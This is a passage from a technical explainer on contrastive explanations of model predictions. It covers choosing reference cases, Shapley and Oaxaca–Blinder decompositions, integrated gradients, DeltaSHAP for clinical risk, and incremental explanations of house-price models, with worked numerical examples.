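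| A typical or average case | What is unusual about this case? | A representative sample of a defined group |
| The same case at an earlier time | What has changed? | The old record and the model that scored it |
| The case the reader expected | Why is the output not what I expected? | The reader's expectation, stated or predicted |

A very similar reference case keeps the list of differences short. It misleads when the most important attribute is the same in both cases, and so is left off the list, or when the similarity measure weights the wrong attributes. For example, two houses with the same floor area and number of bathrooms may look alike in a database but be in very different neighbourhoods.

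Similarity is harder to measure for images, since two photographs of the same object may have few pixels in common. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) presents a method for explaining a neural network that distinguishes teapots from vases. The network represents each image as a list of numbers called an embedding. To explain why the network classified an image as a teapot, the method finds the correctly classified vase image with the closest embedding. It then extracts the visual concepts behind each classification. The explanation consists of the concepts found only in the teapot and those found only in the vase.

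The explanations had a median length of about 17 concepts when the program used only the most relevant ones, and about 100 when it used only the least relevant. Part of this difference arises because each group made up a quarter of the total relevance, and it takes many more weak concepts than strong ones to fill a quarter. The study did not compare the closest vase with a randomly chosen one, so it does not show that similarity made the explanations shorter. It also did not test whether people could use the explanations. Adding visual noise to the images significantly changed the length in every group, but the paper reports shorter explanations in its results and longer ones in its discussion.

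The nearest case with a different outcome can be a real one. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Patrick Winston taught concepts to a program using "near misses", examples that fall outside a category because they lack very few properties. The nearest case can also be counterfactual. Nair and colleagues regard the closest point at which the lender would approve the loan as the most favourable reference for the applicant, because it shows the smallest sufficient change. Maria could get the 40 more points she needs by cutting her card use from 60% to 40%, by earning $20,000 more or by waiting eight years. Which of these is nearest depends on how the lender weighs percentage points against dollars and years, and that weighting can't be determined from the model.

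Some attributes are also easier to change than others, so Nair and colleagues suggest that a lender could search only among those the applicant can change. They also note that the lender estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so a change that barely crosses it today might not be enough after the next update. They add that each applicant gets a different reference, which can be hard to explain to many customers at once.

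Using an average case as the reference shows how someone differs from a group, but the group has to be one the reader cares about. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use an applicant with the highest or nearly the highest values as the reference. Almost everyone falls short of such an applicant on almost everything. Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable.

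Averages can also hide opposite effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour by comparing it with many other hours. On average, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals, while temperature contributed 47. Yet time of day had the largest effect in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects mostly cancelled out.

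For readers who know their own history, the reference can be the same case at an earlier time. Suppose that a year ago Maria had the same income and card use, three years of credit history and no late payments. She would have scored 615 and received the loan. Since then she has lost 60 points for late payments and gained 5 for the extra year of history. This comparison explains why the lender refuses her now, but it omits her card use, which lowered her score by 120 points in both years. If the lender has also changed its model, it can run the current model on last year's record to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data.

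To use the reader's expectation as the reference, the explainer has to know what the reader expected. A system can ask, or it can predict the expectation, as the exercise recommender built by Buçinca and colleagues does. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation doesn't answer the reader's question, as in the pancake scenario. If the prediction is right, the explanation can still mislead when the expectation rests on a mistake. Suppose Maria expected approval because a colleague with "the same record" got a loan, but the colleague has no late payments. The explanation should then correct her belief about the colleague as well as list the differences.

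### Norm theory and the choice of a group

People sometimes form expectations only after an event. In *Norm Theory* (1986), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argue that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind. These include memories of similar events and imagined versions of the event. People find it easier to imagine a change to something exceptional than to something routine. In one example, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker who robs them. The first driver almost never picks up hitchhikers, and the second often does. Most people expect the first driver to feel more regret, because it is easier to imagine him driving past.

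Kahneman and Miller treat a why-question as a request to explain the contrast between what happened and a more normal alternative. If they are right, asking Maria before the decision what she expects may not reveal the best reference case. She may not think of her colleague, or of the year when she paid every bill on time, until after the refusal.

Merrick and Taly apply this idea to methods that compare a prediction with a group of references. Software for these methods usually has a default group, such as all the training data, but Merrick and Taly want people to choose the group by first writing down a contrastive question that specifies which cases count as normal. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted. The explainer then calculates the contributions against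 a sample from that group and, before reporting an average, checks whether it represents the individual comparisons well.

The same reasoning favours comparing Maria with applicants who just passed, the nearest group with the outcome she wanted. Merrick and Taly compared the Lending Club borrower with all accepted applicants, but for Maria that group would also include people far above the pass mark. Their case studies show that the contributions depend on the reference group, but they did not test which group people find most natural or learn most from.

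### When a reference misleads

An important attribute can disappear from the explanation because the reference shares it, as the bathrooms did in the house example. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example from simulated credit records. An applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. The overdue debt was the leading reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit became the leading reason when the comparison was limited to narrowly passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average. The overdue debt still counted against the applicant, but it explained less of the gap because these references had similar problems.

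An explainer can detect this by checking the standalone list for large contributions that are missing from the differences. The explainer can then fix it by stating the shared attributes, as Koopmann and colleagues do, or by adding a second reference that lacks them.

An unrepresentative reference can often be recognized by an odd attribute dominating the explanation. Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. One method creates references by giving every possible value of an attribute the same chance. Relative to these references, a lack of capital gains lowered one person's predicted probability by 0.79, and no other attribute changed it by more than 0.04. But more than 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains, so the method was comparing this person with an unrealistic population. When the references were drawn from the real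 data, the lack of capital gains lowered the probability by only 0.03, and marital status had the largest effect.

Even real references can give an unstable answer if there are too few. With 100 references, the average contribution of time of day in the bicycle example was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using all the test data narrowed the interval to 0.0 to 5.1. A larger sample does not help when the references fall into distinct groups, so Merrick and Taly also clustered references that gave similar explanations. In the income example, more than half of the references were so similar to the person that they revealed almost no differences. In another cluster, with about 4% of the references, capital gains accounted for a drop of 0.70. An explainer can report such clusters separately instead of averaging them.

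Some references describe cases that could not exist. Suppose one applicant owes $1,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, or 10%, and another owes $4,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit, or 90%. Their average debt is $2,750, their average limit is $7,500 and their average percentage used is 50%. No applicant could have all three values, because $2,750 is only about 37% of $7,500. The same problem arises when a program changes only one of the three attributes. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid it by treating balance, limit and percentage used as a single block and always replacing them together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a related grouping, in which several measures of credit history form one reason that a lender can give the applicant. Checking for values that contradict each other will catch many impossible references, and using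 a real case as the reference avoids impossible averages.

The hardest failure to detect is a reference chosen to make a decision look good. If Maria's lender would rather not discuss income, it can compare her with the similar approved applicant, who has the same income. The explanation then omits income, even though every number in it is correct. The CFPB forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason for a refusal, but which reasons are principal depends partly on the comparison.

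A lender may be choosing references selectively if the type of reference varies between applicants without a stated rule, or if the leading reason changes when someone tries another equally reasonable reference. To avoid this suspicion, the lender can fix a rule before it sees the applications, such as "always compare with applicants who just passed", and state the rule and the reason for it in each explanation. It can also show two references, so that Maria learns that she uses more of her card limit than people who just passed, and that an approved applicant with the same income had no late payments. This makes the explanation longer, but she no longer has to trust the lender's choice of a single comparison.

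## Dividing the difference between two cases among their attributes

The reference case determines the gap between the two predictions, but not each attribute's share, which is the part of the gap that the explanation assigns to it. In a linear model that uses the same factors for both cases, an attribute's share is its factor times the difference in its value between the cases. For House A and House B, the shares are $38,000 for living area and −$30,000 for grade. Each share depends on only one attribute, so the order in which an explainer works through the attributes doesn't matter.

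This stops being true when the factors differ between the two cases, or when the model does more than add up separate contributions.

### When the factors change too

Let *w* and *x* be the old factor and value, and let Δ*w* and Δ*x* be the amounts by which they change. The new contribution is (*w* + Δ*w*)(*x* + Δ*x*). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old contribution *wx* leaves three parts:

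*w′x′* − *wx* = *w*Δ*x* + *x*Δ*w* + Δ*w*Δ*x*

For the houses of 2,000 and 3,000 square feet compared earlier, the factor rises from $95,000 to $215,000 per thousand square feet.

| Part | Formula | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed value at the old factor | *w*Δ*x* | $95,000 × 1 | $95,000 |
| Changed factor at the old value | *x*Δ*w* | $120,000 × 2 | $240,000 |
| Joint term | Δ*w*Δ*x* | $120,000 × 1 | $120,000 |
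| Total | | | $455,000 |

The joint term is the extra thousand square feet multiplied by the increase in the factor, so it is zero unless both the value and the factor have changed. A two-part split must assign this term to the value, the factor, or both. Adding it to the factor gives $95,000 for the value and $360,000 for the factor, while adding it to the value gives $215,000 and $240,000. These are the two splits shown earlier. Dividing it equally gives $155,000 for the value and $300,000 for the factor, which is the same as pricing the extra space at the midpoint factor of $155,000.

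The fixed amount usually changes too, and its change should be counted with the changed factors. In the study by Bo and colleagues, it fell by $963,000 between typical and large houses, so the higher rate for living area and the lower fixed amount together reduce the price by $723,000. An explainer should be wary of reporting these two effects separately, because their sizes depend on the point from which living area is measured. If living area were measured in square feet above 2,000, the smaller house would have a living area of zero, and the higher rate would add nothing to its price. The fixed amount would then fall by $723,000 instead of $963,000, although every prediction would stay the same.

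Economists have used this kind of split since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version to study wage gaps. The values are a group's averages for attributes such as education and experience, and the factors are what the labour market pays for each. *Interpreting the Caste-based Earning Gaps in the Indian Labour Market* (2021) applies the three-part form to two caste groups. The part for changed values estimates how much the lower-paid group's average earnings would change if its members had the other group's characteristics. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, also gives three parts, but the original scheme has only two because, as *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out, it adds the joint effect to either the part for changed values or the part for changed factors.

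That assignment can reverse a conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one group of patients with raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With the factors fitted to women, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With the factors fitted to men, they accounted for −0.7 points, as if men had arrived in slightly better condition.

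Such a reversal can happen with House A and House B. If another group's factor for grade were $50,000 instead of $30,000, the effects of the houses' two differences would add up to −$12,000 instead of +$8,000.

Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the intensive care data. More flexible models did not eliminate the problem. At least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression, 62 with a neural network and 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model. Only 2, 17 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even these counts call for caution, because in the heart-rate example, which they present as a significant reversal, only the women's figure is distinguishable from zero.

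### When the model multiplies its attributes

Suppose a model prices a house by multiplying its living area by a local rate. The reference house has 2,000 square feet at a rate of $100 per square foot, so its price is $200,000. The new house has 3,000 square feet at a rate of $150 per square foot, so its price is $450,000. To divide the $250,000 difference between area and rate, an explainer can turn the reference house into the new one by changing one attribute at a time.

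| Order | Intermediate house | Share of area | Share of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area first | (3, 100), price 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Rate first | (2, 150), price 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Average | | 125 | 125 |

Whichever attribute changes second gets the larger share, because the other attribute has already grown by then. Each change on its own adds 100, and the remaining 50 is a joint term like the one in the linear example. The model does not determine which attribute should get it.

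Sometimes the circumstances determine the order in which to change the attributes. If the two cases are records of one house, and the local rate rose in January before the owner built an extension in June, then the rate added 100 and the extension added 150. Two different houses have no such history to determine the order. Businesses often choose the order by convention. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which analyses revenue as units sold times average price, the usual decomposition changes the price first and the number of units second.

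The averages in the last row are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For *n* attributes, the calculation goes through every possible order:

share of attribute *i* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [prediction just after *i* changes − prediction just before]

The sum runs over all *n*! orders. At each step, the attributes that have already changed have the new case's values, and the others keep the reference case's values. Sarpong and Commey review Shapley's proof that only this division meets four conditions:

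- The shares add up to the whole difference.
- An attribute that never affects the prediction gets nothing.
- Two attributes with interchangeable effects get equal shares.
- The shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares.

These conditions make the average a reasonable convention, but neither order of changes assigns 125 to area. Quintero and colleagues therefore object to averaging, which can combine a positive and a negative figure. In the intensive care example, the average is 0.7 points, a small positive effect that hides the disagreement between the two figures. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions.

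The calculation also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes have about 3.6 million orders and 1,024 combinations of old and new values. Sarpong and Commey consider an exact answer generally infeasible above 20 attributes. Programs usually average over a random sample of orders instead.

### Subtracting two standalone lists

Many systems already produce a separate list of Shapley values for each case, measured from a common reference case called the baseline. Subtracting one list from the other correctly explains the gap between two cases when the model is linear with fixed factors, because the baseline cancels out. For the model that multiplies area by rate, subtracting the lists can give a wrong answer.

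A baseline house has an area of 1 and a rate of 100, so its price is 100. The reference house differs from it only in area, so area gets the whole price difference of 100. The new house differs from the baseline in both attributes and costs 350 more. If area changes first, it contributes 200 and rate contributes 150. If rate changes first, area contributes 300 and rate contributes 50. The average contributions are therefore 250 for area and 100 for rate.

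| Calculation | Area | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference house, counted from the baseline | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| New house, counted from the baseline | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Second list minus first list | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Direct comparison of the two houses | 125 | 125 | 250 |

The last two rows both add up to 250, but they measure different things. The direct comparison starts from the reference house and measures how much of the price difference comes from each changed attribute. The subtraction measures how much more each attribute adds to the new house than to the reference house, when both are compared with the baseline house. It therefore depends on a third house that the reader may never have heard of. With a baseline of zero area and a zero rate, the subtraction gives 125 for each attribute.

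Subtraction can also give a share to an attribute that did not change. Suppose a house keeps its area of 3 while the local rate rises from 100 to 150. Area's share in the standalone list rises from 200 to 250, because the same extra space is worth more at a higher rate. Subtraction therefore assigns 50 of the increase to area and 100 to the rate. A direct comparison assigns all 150 to the rate, as a reader asking what changed would expect.

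Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) present *Delta-XAI*, a framework for explaining how predictions change over time, and set out when subtraction is acceptable. Each list must add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline, both lists must use the same baseline, and the explanation method must be linear. A method is linear in this sense if it explains the difference between two predictions by the difference between their explanations. The AI model itself need not be linear. Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet these requirements. The subtracted shares then add up to the change in the prediction, but as the houses show, they need not match a direct comparison. Kim and colleagues warn that subtraction often produces implausible results when these requirements are not met.

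Subtraction is a more natural choice when the case stays the same and the model changes. *Delta-Audit* (2025) uses it to compare two versions of a model on one case. The attributes keep their values, so only the model's use of those values can have changed. Both explanations must still be of the same output. If the old version classified a message as spam and the new one did not, subtracting an explanation of "spam" from an explanation of "not spam" would be meaningless. *Delta-Audit* avoids this by scoring both versions on the class that the new version predicts.

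### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Two common methods for neural networks also count from a reference case. Integrated gradients moves from the reference to the new case in a straight line, changing all the attributes together in tiny steps. At each step it multiplies the change in an attribute by the model's sensitivity to that attribute at that point, and it then adds up the results. For reference values *r* and new values *x*, with *f* as the model:

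share of attribute *i* = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> (*r* + *t*(*x* − *r*)) d*t*

Along the path from (2, 100) to (3, 150), the rate averages 125, so the extra unit of area is worth 125. The area averages 2.5, so the extra 50 in the rate is also worth 125. These amounts match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. If the model multiplied the rate by the square of the area, and the path began at zero for both, integrated gradients would assign two thirds of the price to area and one third to the rate, while Shapley values would assign half to each.

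DeepLIFT runs the network on both cases and records how much each internal unit's activity differs. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs, until it reaches the attributes. The attributes' shares also add up to the difference between the two outputs. Software for either method often uses zeros as the reference, but the person explaining the prediction can supply a real, comparable house instead.

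### Explaining a change in a patient's risk

Hospital monitoring systems recalculate a patient's risk as new measurements arrive. A 40% risk of sepsis is good news if the previous figure was 70% and alarming if it was 10%, but a standalone explanation of the 40% doesn't distinguish the two. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, adapt Shapley values to explain the change. Their program works in three steps:

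1. It calculates the risk with the newest measurements and again without them, using the last earlier value of each in its place.
2. It restores the new measurements one at a time in a random order and records how much each one moves the risk.
3. It repeats this for 25 orders, averages the results and scales them to add up to the total difference.

The difference in step 1 may not equal the change in score on the clinician's screen. The previous score came from a window of data that ended one time step earlier, while step 1 uses the current window with old values filled in.

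The developers tested DeltaSHAP on two collections of intensive care records, each covering about 40,000 stays. From each patient's newest measurements, they removed the quarter that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the predicted risk changed. A better explanation should produce a larger change. In the MIMIC-III records, where the model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours, DeltaSHAP scored 22.6, and the next best of eight other methods, DeepLIFT, scored 14.0. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter should change the risk very little, and DeltaSHAP scored 3.0 on this test against 14.1 for the next best method. DeltaSHAP was also the fastest. It ranked first on five of six measures in each collection, although the paper's text describes it as better than every rival throughout.

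The test also suits DeltaSHAP because both replace removed measurements with earlier values. When DeltaSHAP used zeros instead, its score fell from 22.6 to 8.5, below the scores of most rival methods. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from the choice of replacement rather than from Shapley averaging. Using a single random order instead of 100 lowered the score only from 22.6 to 22.1. However, the test depends on how an explanation ranks the measurements, so it is weak evidence of how much the sizes of the shares vary with the order.

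DeltaSHAP assigns the whole change to the newest measurements, and its developers acknowledge that it may miss the delayed effects of earlier ones. The *Delta-XAI* framework includes these effects by dividing a change in predicted risk among new measurements, measurements still in the window whose effect has changed, and old measurements that have dropped out. For example, a patient's predicted risk can fall simply because a bad reading from the day before is no longer in the data.

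The framework's own explanation method, SWING, is a form of integrated gradients that follows a path through the patient's recent records instead of a straight line from zeros. On the MIMIC-III records, it beat 14 other methods on seven of nine measures. This test again replaced values with earlier ones.

A separate test did not reproduce SWING's advantage. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) tested its own version of SWING for monitoring datacentre equipment. At 50 time steps during simulated temperature faults, it masked the readings that each method ranked highest and checked whether the change in the fault score shrank. Masking the readings chosen by subtracting one integrated-gradients list from another, both with a zero baseline, reduced the change by 0.024 on average, while masking the readings that SWING chose increased it slightly, by 0.015. The masking replaced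 readings with zeros on a normalized scale, which may favour methods that use zero as their baseline, just as the hospital tests may favour methods that use earlier values. The result comes from simulated faults and a single trained model, so it does not show that subtraction is generally better.

To reduce computation, the program in the same study calculates a new explanation only when the score or the readings depart from their recent pattern, or when the last explanation is too old. This happened at about 8% of time steps in the temperature data. At other time steps, the program displays the previous explanation and labels it as previous, because an explanation of the last alarm does not explain the latest change in the score.

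*DynSurvX* (2026) assigns Shapley values to different periods in a patient's history, which shows when the important measurements occurred. Although it accounts for time, it explains a single risk estimate, not the difference between two.

None of the tests of DeltaSHAP, SWING or *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* involved clinicians or operators using the explanations. The hospital papers include individual cases, such as one in which DeltaSHAP attributed a large share of a rise in risk to a drop in oxygen saturation from 92% to 60%. Such a case makes medical sense but does not show that a doctor would have understood or acted on the explanation.

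### Checks before showing the shares

The explainer should check whether the shares add up to the difference between the AI model's two predictions. Shares from a surrogate model will add up to the surrogate's difference, which may be quite far from the AI's. Approximation can also leave a gap. For integrated gradients, the gap shrinks as the steps get smaller, and Rajkumar and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.0002 on a score between 0 and 1. Any scaling should come after this check, because it forces the total to match and hides errors. A correct total is also only weak evidence that the individual shares are right, since 100 and 150 add up to 250, but so do 125 and 125.

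An attribute's share can depend on the order in which the attributes are changed. With two attributes, the explainer can calculate both orders. With many, a program that samples orders can record the highest and lowest share it finds for each attribute. The explanation might then read, "The larger area adds about $125,000, or between $100,000 and $150,000 depending on the order in which attributes are counted." If an attribute's share is positive in some orders and negative in others, the average is misleading, and the reader should see both the highest and lowest shares.

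Some of the intermediate cases may be unrealistic. Suppose the reference is a 600-square-foot studio with one bathroom and the new case is a 4,000-square-foot house with five. Changing the attributes in some orders produces a studio with five bathrooms. The AI model was probably never trained on one, so its predicted price is unreliable, but that price still affects the attributes' shares of the difference. Kim and colleagues measured a similar problem in the hospital data. On their scale of how unrealistic the altered records were, replacing measurements with zeros scored 0.84, with averages 0.22 and with the patient's own earlier values 0.09.

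Using a closer reference case produces fewer strange combinations of attribute values. Changing related attributes as a block, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with credit records, also reduces them.

To compare two groups, the explainer must also choose whose values to combine with whose. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends the Oaxaca–Blinder split to any predictive model. It divides the gap into a part due to changed values and a part due to a changed model. This step requires no mixed cases, because each person keeps a complete set of real values. Mixed cases are needed only to divide the first part among individual attributes. For that step, Koh pairs members of the two groups so that swapping values between partners alters them as little as possible. If the two groups have identical distributions of attributes, every member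 is paired with an exact match and no attribute gets a share. Random pairing doesn't guarantee this, because it can create mixed cases found in neither group.

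## Explaining unusual cases as changes to a base set of factors

If an AI system prices large houses using different factors from small ones, people must learn two sets of factors to predict its prices. Bo and colleagues designed the incremental explanation to make this easier by giving one base set of factors for typical cases and then only the changes for unusual ones. The reference is therefore the base set of factors instead of a particular house.

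Bo and colleagues took the idea from teaching. Physics students first learn Newton's mechanics, which works well at everyday speeds, and later learn how relativity changes it for very fast objects. The researchers argue that people can also understand a complicated model by starting with a simple explanation and adding to it. Earlier methods for explaining groups of cases fitted each group closely, but with little regard for how much a reader would have to remember or how one group's factors related to another's.

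Their studies compare the incremental explanation with three others. The counts below are for their house data, which have four attributes (bathrooms, living area, build grade and age) and a fixed amount.

| Explanation | What the reader sees | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One set of factors for every house | 5 |
| Separate | One set for smaller houses and another for large ones | 10 |
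| Incremental | One base set, plus changes for large houses | 8 |
| Local | A new set for each house | 5 per house |

Bo and colleagues call the separate explanation "subglobal". The incremental explanation uses eight numbers instead of ten because two of the five possible changes are zero. This difference is small, so a large advantage over the separate explanation would have to come partly from showing how the two groups are related.

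### Splitting the cases into two groups

The method divides the cases with a linear model tree. An ordinary decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case at the end of a branch the same prediction. A linear model tree has a linear formula at the end of each branch instead. To find the best split, the program works through four steps:

1. Choose an attribute and a threshold, such as a living area of 2,500 square feet.
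2. Fit one linear formula to the AI's predictions for cases below the threshold, and another to its predictions for the rest.
3. Measure how far the two formulas together miss the AI's predictions.
4. Repeat with other attributes and thresholds, and keep the split with the smallest error.

The program labels the larger group "typical" and the smaller one "outlier", but a developer can choose differently to suit a convention or a reader's interests. The errors reported for the two groups of houses imply that about 27% of the houses were above the 2,500-square-foot threshold, so these "outliers" were not rare.

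A tree can keep dividing its groups, but Bo and colleagues stopped after one split. They also limited the rule to one attribute so readers can quickly tell which group a house belongs to. A more flexible method might have separated the groups by a weighted sum of bathrooms and grade, which few people could check in their heads.

Where the threshold is set affects what readers learn from the explanation. Bo and colleagues moved it from the 10th to the 90th percentile of living area and refitted the factors each time. The changes for bathrooms and grade stayed close to zero throughout. The change for living area was zero whenever the threshold was below 1,800 square feet. A developer who set the threshold that low would have told readers that extra space is worth the same in both groups.

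### Base factors and increments

Let *w* be the base factors, *x* the attribute values and *b* the fixed amount, with Δ marking the increments, or changes, for large houses. The explanation's price is then

*b* + Σ*wx* for a typical house, and

(*b* + Δ*b*) + Σ(*w* + Δ*w*)*x* for a large one.

Any two sets of factors can take this form, since the second set always equals the first plus the differences. The form alone therefore saves the reader nothing. The saving comes from how the program chooses the numbers. It fits both groups together and looks for the values that minimize

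Σ(explanation's price − AI's price)² + λ(|Δ*b*| + Σ|Δ*w*|)

The first part measures unfaithfulness. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the size of each increment, at a rate λ that the developer sets. If λ were zero, the result would be the separate explanation written in another form, while a very high λ would reduce every increment to zero and leave the global explanation.

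The L1 penalty can make an increment exactly zero, which a penalty on squared increments would rarely do. Consider one increment on its own. Suppose the value that fits the AI best is *d*, and that choosing Δ*w* instead raises the squared error by *a*(Δ*w* − *d*)². Minimizing *a*(Δ*w* − *d*)² + λ|Δ*w*| gives

- Δ*w* = 0 if *d* lies between −λ/2*a* and λ/2*a*,
- otherwise, *d* moved towards zero by λ/2*a*.

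The penalty therefore removes small increments and shrinks large ones. In practice the increments affect one another, so the program adjusts them all together in small steps, but the penalty has the same effect.

As written, the penalty also depends on the units. An increment of $120,000 per thousand square feet is the same as $120 per square foot, but the penalty on the second number would be a thousand times smaller. Developers can avoid this by putting the attributes on a common scale before fitting the factors.

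Participants in the study saw these factors, rounded as shown here. The second column comes from the separate explanation and gives the factors for smaller houses when they don't also have to apply to large houses.

| Attribute | Separate factor, smaller houses | Base factor | Increment for large houses | Total for large houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms, each | $16,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
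| Living area, per 1,000 sq ft | $63,000 | $95,000 | +$120,000 | $215,000 |
| Grade, per point | $120,000 | $140,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Age, per year | $2,500 | $3,100 | +$760 | $3,860 |
| Fixed amount | −$697,000 | −$917,000 | −$371,000 | −$1,288,000 |

The base factors differ from the best factors for smaller houses because the penalty pulls the two groups' factors together. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, gives rates of $63,000 per thousand square feet for small houses and $240,000 for large ones. The $63,000 rate comes from the separate explanation, and the $240,000 rate presumably does too. The incremental explanation raises the lower rate to $95,000 and reduces the higher one to $215,000, narrowing the gap from $177,000 to $120,000.

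The fixed amounts of −$697,000 and −$1,660,000 quoted earlier beside the incremental rates also come from the separate explanation. In the incremental explanation, the fixed amount falls by $371,000 between the groups, not by $963,000. The paper's opening example, in which a bathroom is worth $17,000 in a small house and $51,000 more in a large one, is only an illustration. In the explanation that participants saw, a bathroom adds about $25,000 to any house.

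### A large house worked through

One house in the study's training material is 16 years old and has 2,800 square feet, 2½ bathrooms and a grade of 9. To find the contribution of living area, the reader first multiplies 2.8 by the base rate of $95,000 to get $266,000. Because the house is above the threshold, the reader then adds 2.8 × $120,000, or $336,000, for a total of $602,000. For a house of 1,500 square feet, only the base rate would apply, and the contribution would be $142,500.

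| Attribute | Calculation | Contribution shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2.5 × $25,000 | $64,000 |
| Living area | 2.8 × ($95,000 + $120,000) | $600,000 |
| Grade | 9 × $140,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Age | 16 × ($3,100 + $760) | $62,000 |
| Fixed amount | −$917,000 − $371,000 | −$1,290,000 |
| Explanation's price | | $667,000 |
| AI's price | | $645,000 |

The contributions in the last column add up to $636,000, $31,000 less than the total on the screen. The program calculated with exact numbers but rounded most of what it displayed to two significant figures. Participants could see the exact numbers by pointing at the rounded ones, but someone who added the displayed contributions by hand would have found a discrepancy larger than the explanation's error.

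The increments look large individually but nearly cancel out. Relative to the base factors, the large-house rates add $336,000 for living area and about $12,000 for age, while the change in the fixed amount subtracts $371,000, so the price is about $23,000 lower. A reader who remembers that space is worth more in large houses but forgets the change in the fixed amount will overestimate the price by $371,000.

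The two formulas also do not have to agree at the threshold. For a 20-year-old house of exactly 2,500 square feet, the increments add $300,000 and $15,000 and subtract $371,000, so the explanation implies that the house would lose about $56,000 in value on reaching the threshold. This drop comes from fitting two straight lines to a more complicated model, but a reader could easily mistake it for something the AI does.

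### Faithfulness on three datasets

The AI model for house prices was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Bo and colleagues trained it on sales in King County, Washington. They had considered the New York prices that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used in a similar study, but a single linear formula predicted those almost perfectly, so a more detailed explanation would have added nothing. Bo and colleagues kept four of the 22 attributes recorded for the 21,613 King County houses, to keep the explanation manageable for participants.

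They also tested the method on medical records, where the model estimates the risk of heart disease, and on cars, where it predicts fuel economy. The best splits were at age 58 and 92 horsepower. The table gives the average difference between each explanation's output and the model's.

| Dataset | Cases | Global | Separate | Incremental | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sales | 21,613 | $68,400 | $48,500 | $53,800 | $32,400 |
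| Heart disease, percentage points | 1,025 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Fuel economy, miles per gallon | 398 | 1.91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.53 |

On the house data, the incremental explanation achieves nearly three quarters of the separate explanation's improvement over the global one. On the other two datasets, it achieves more than 90%. Local explanations are the most faithful on all three datasets.

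The explanations rank in the same order for a 66-year-old house of 1,500 square feet. The AI priced it at $336,000. The local explanation matched that almost exactly, the separate one gave $314,000, and the incremental one gave $296,000.

The penalty reduced faithfulness more for typical houses than for large ones. For typical houses, the average error was $41,300 with the incremental explanation and $35,100 with the separate one. For large houses, the figures were $87,700 and $85,100. Both groups share the same base factors, so making large houses easier to learn about made the explanation of typical houses less faithful.

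Bo and colleagues also fitted the same formulas directly to the real outcomes, to see whether a simple model could replace the AI. For house prices, the incremental model was nearly as accurate as the random forest, with an average error of $139,800 compared with $132,500. A developer who could accept that difference could use the incremental model on its own and would not need a surrogate, or need to check whether one was faithful. For heart disease, the incremental model was right about 71% of the time and the random forest about 85%, so replacing the AI would roughly double the number of wrong predictions.

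### Fourteen students thinking aloud

Before the main experiment, Bo and colleagues watched 14 university students use the explanations in hour-long video calls. Each student started with the global explanation and then tried one to three of the others, with three houses for each. The students described their reasoning aloud while estimating the AI's predictions. The researchers answered questions during the task, so they did not report how accurate the estimates were.

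Most of the students preferred factors that varied between houses. One thought it was unrealistic for a bathroom to always be worth the same, while another found fixed factors more intuitive. Several could explain the increments to themselves. One reasoned that bigger houses would have more expensive land. Another expected extra space to be worth less in a house that was already large, but the fitted factors imply the opposite.

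Some students thought the incremental explanation would be easier to remember than two separate sets of factors because it had fewer numbers. One also believed it would give more accurate values. Bo and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily true, and in their tests the incremental explanation was slightly less faithful than the separate one. People may therefore trust an explanation that feels orderly more than its accuracy warrants.

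For a large house, the reader has to add each increment to its base factor before multiplying, whereas the separate explanation gives the finished factor. One student, quoted earlier, found these extra sums time-consuming. The incremental explanation may therefore be easier to remember but slower to apply. The order of the session could also have affected these opinions, because everyone had already practised with the global explanation, and the incremental one extends its layout.

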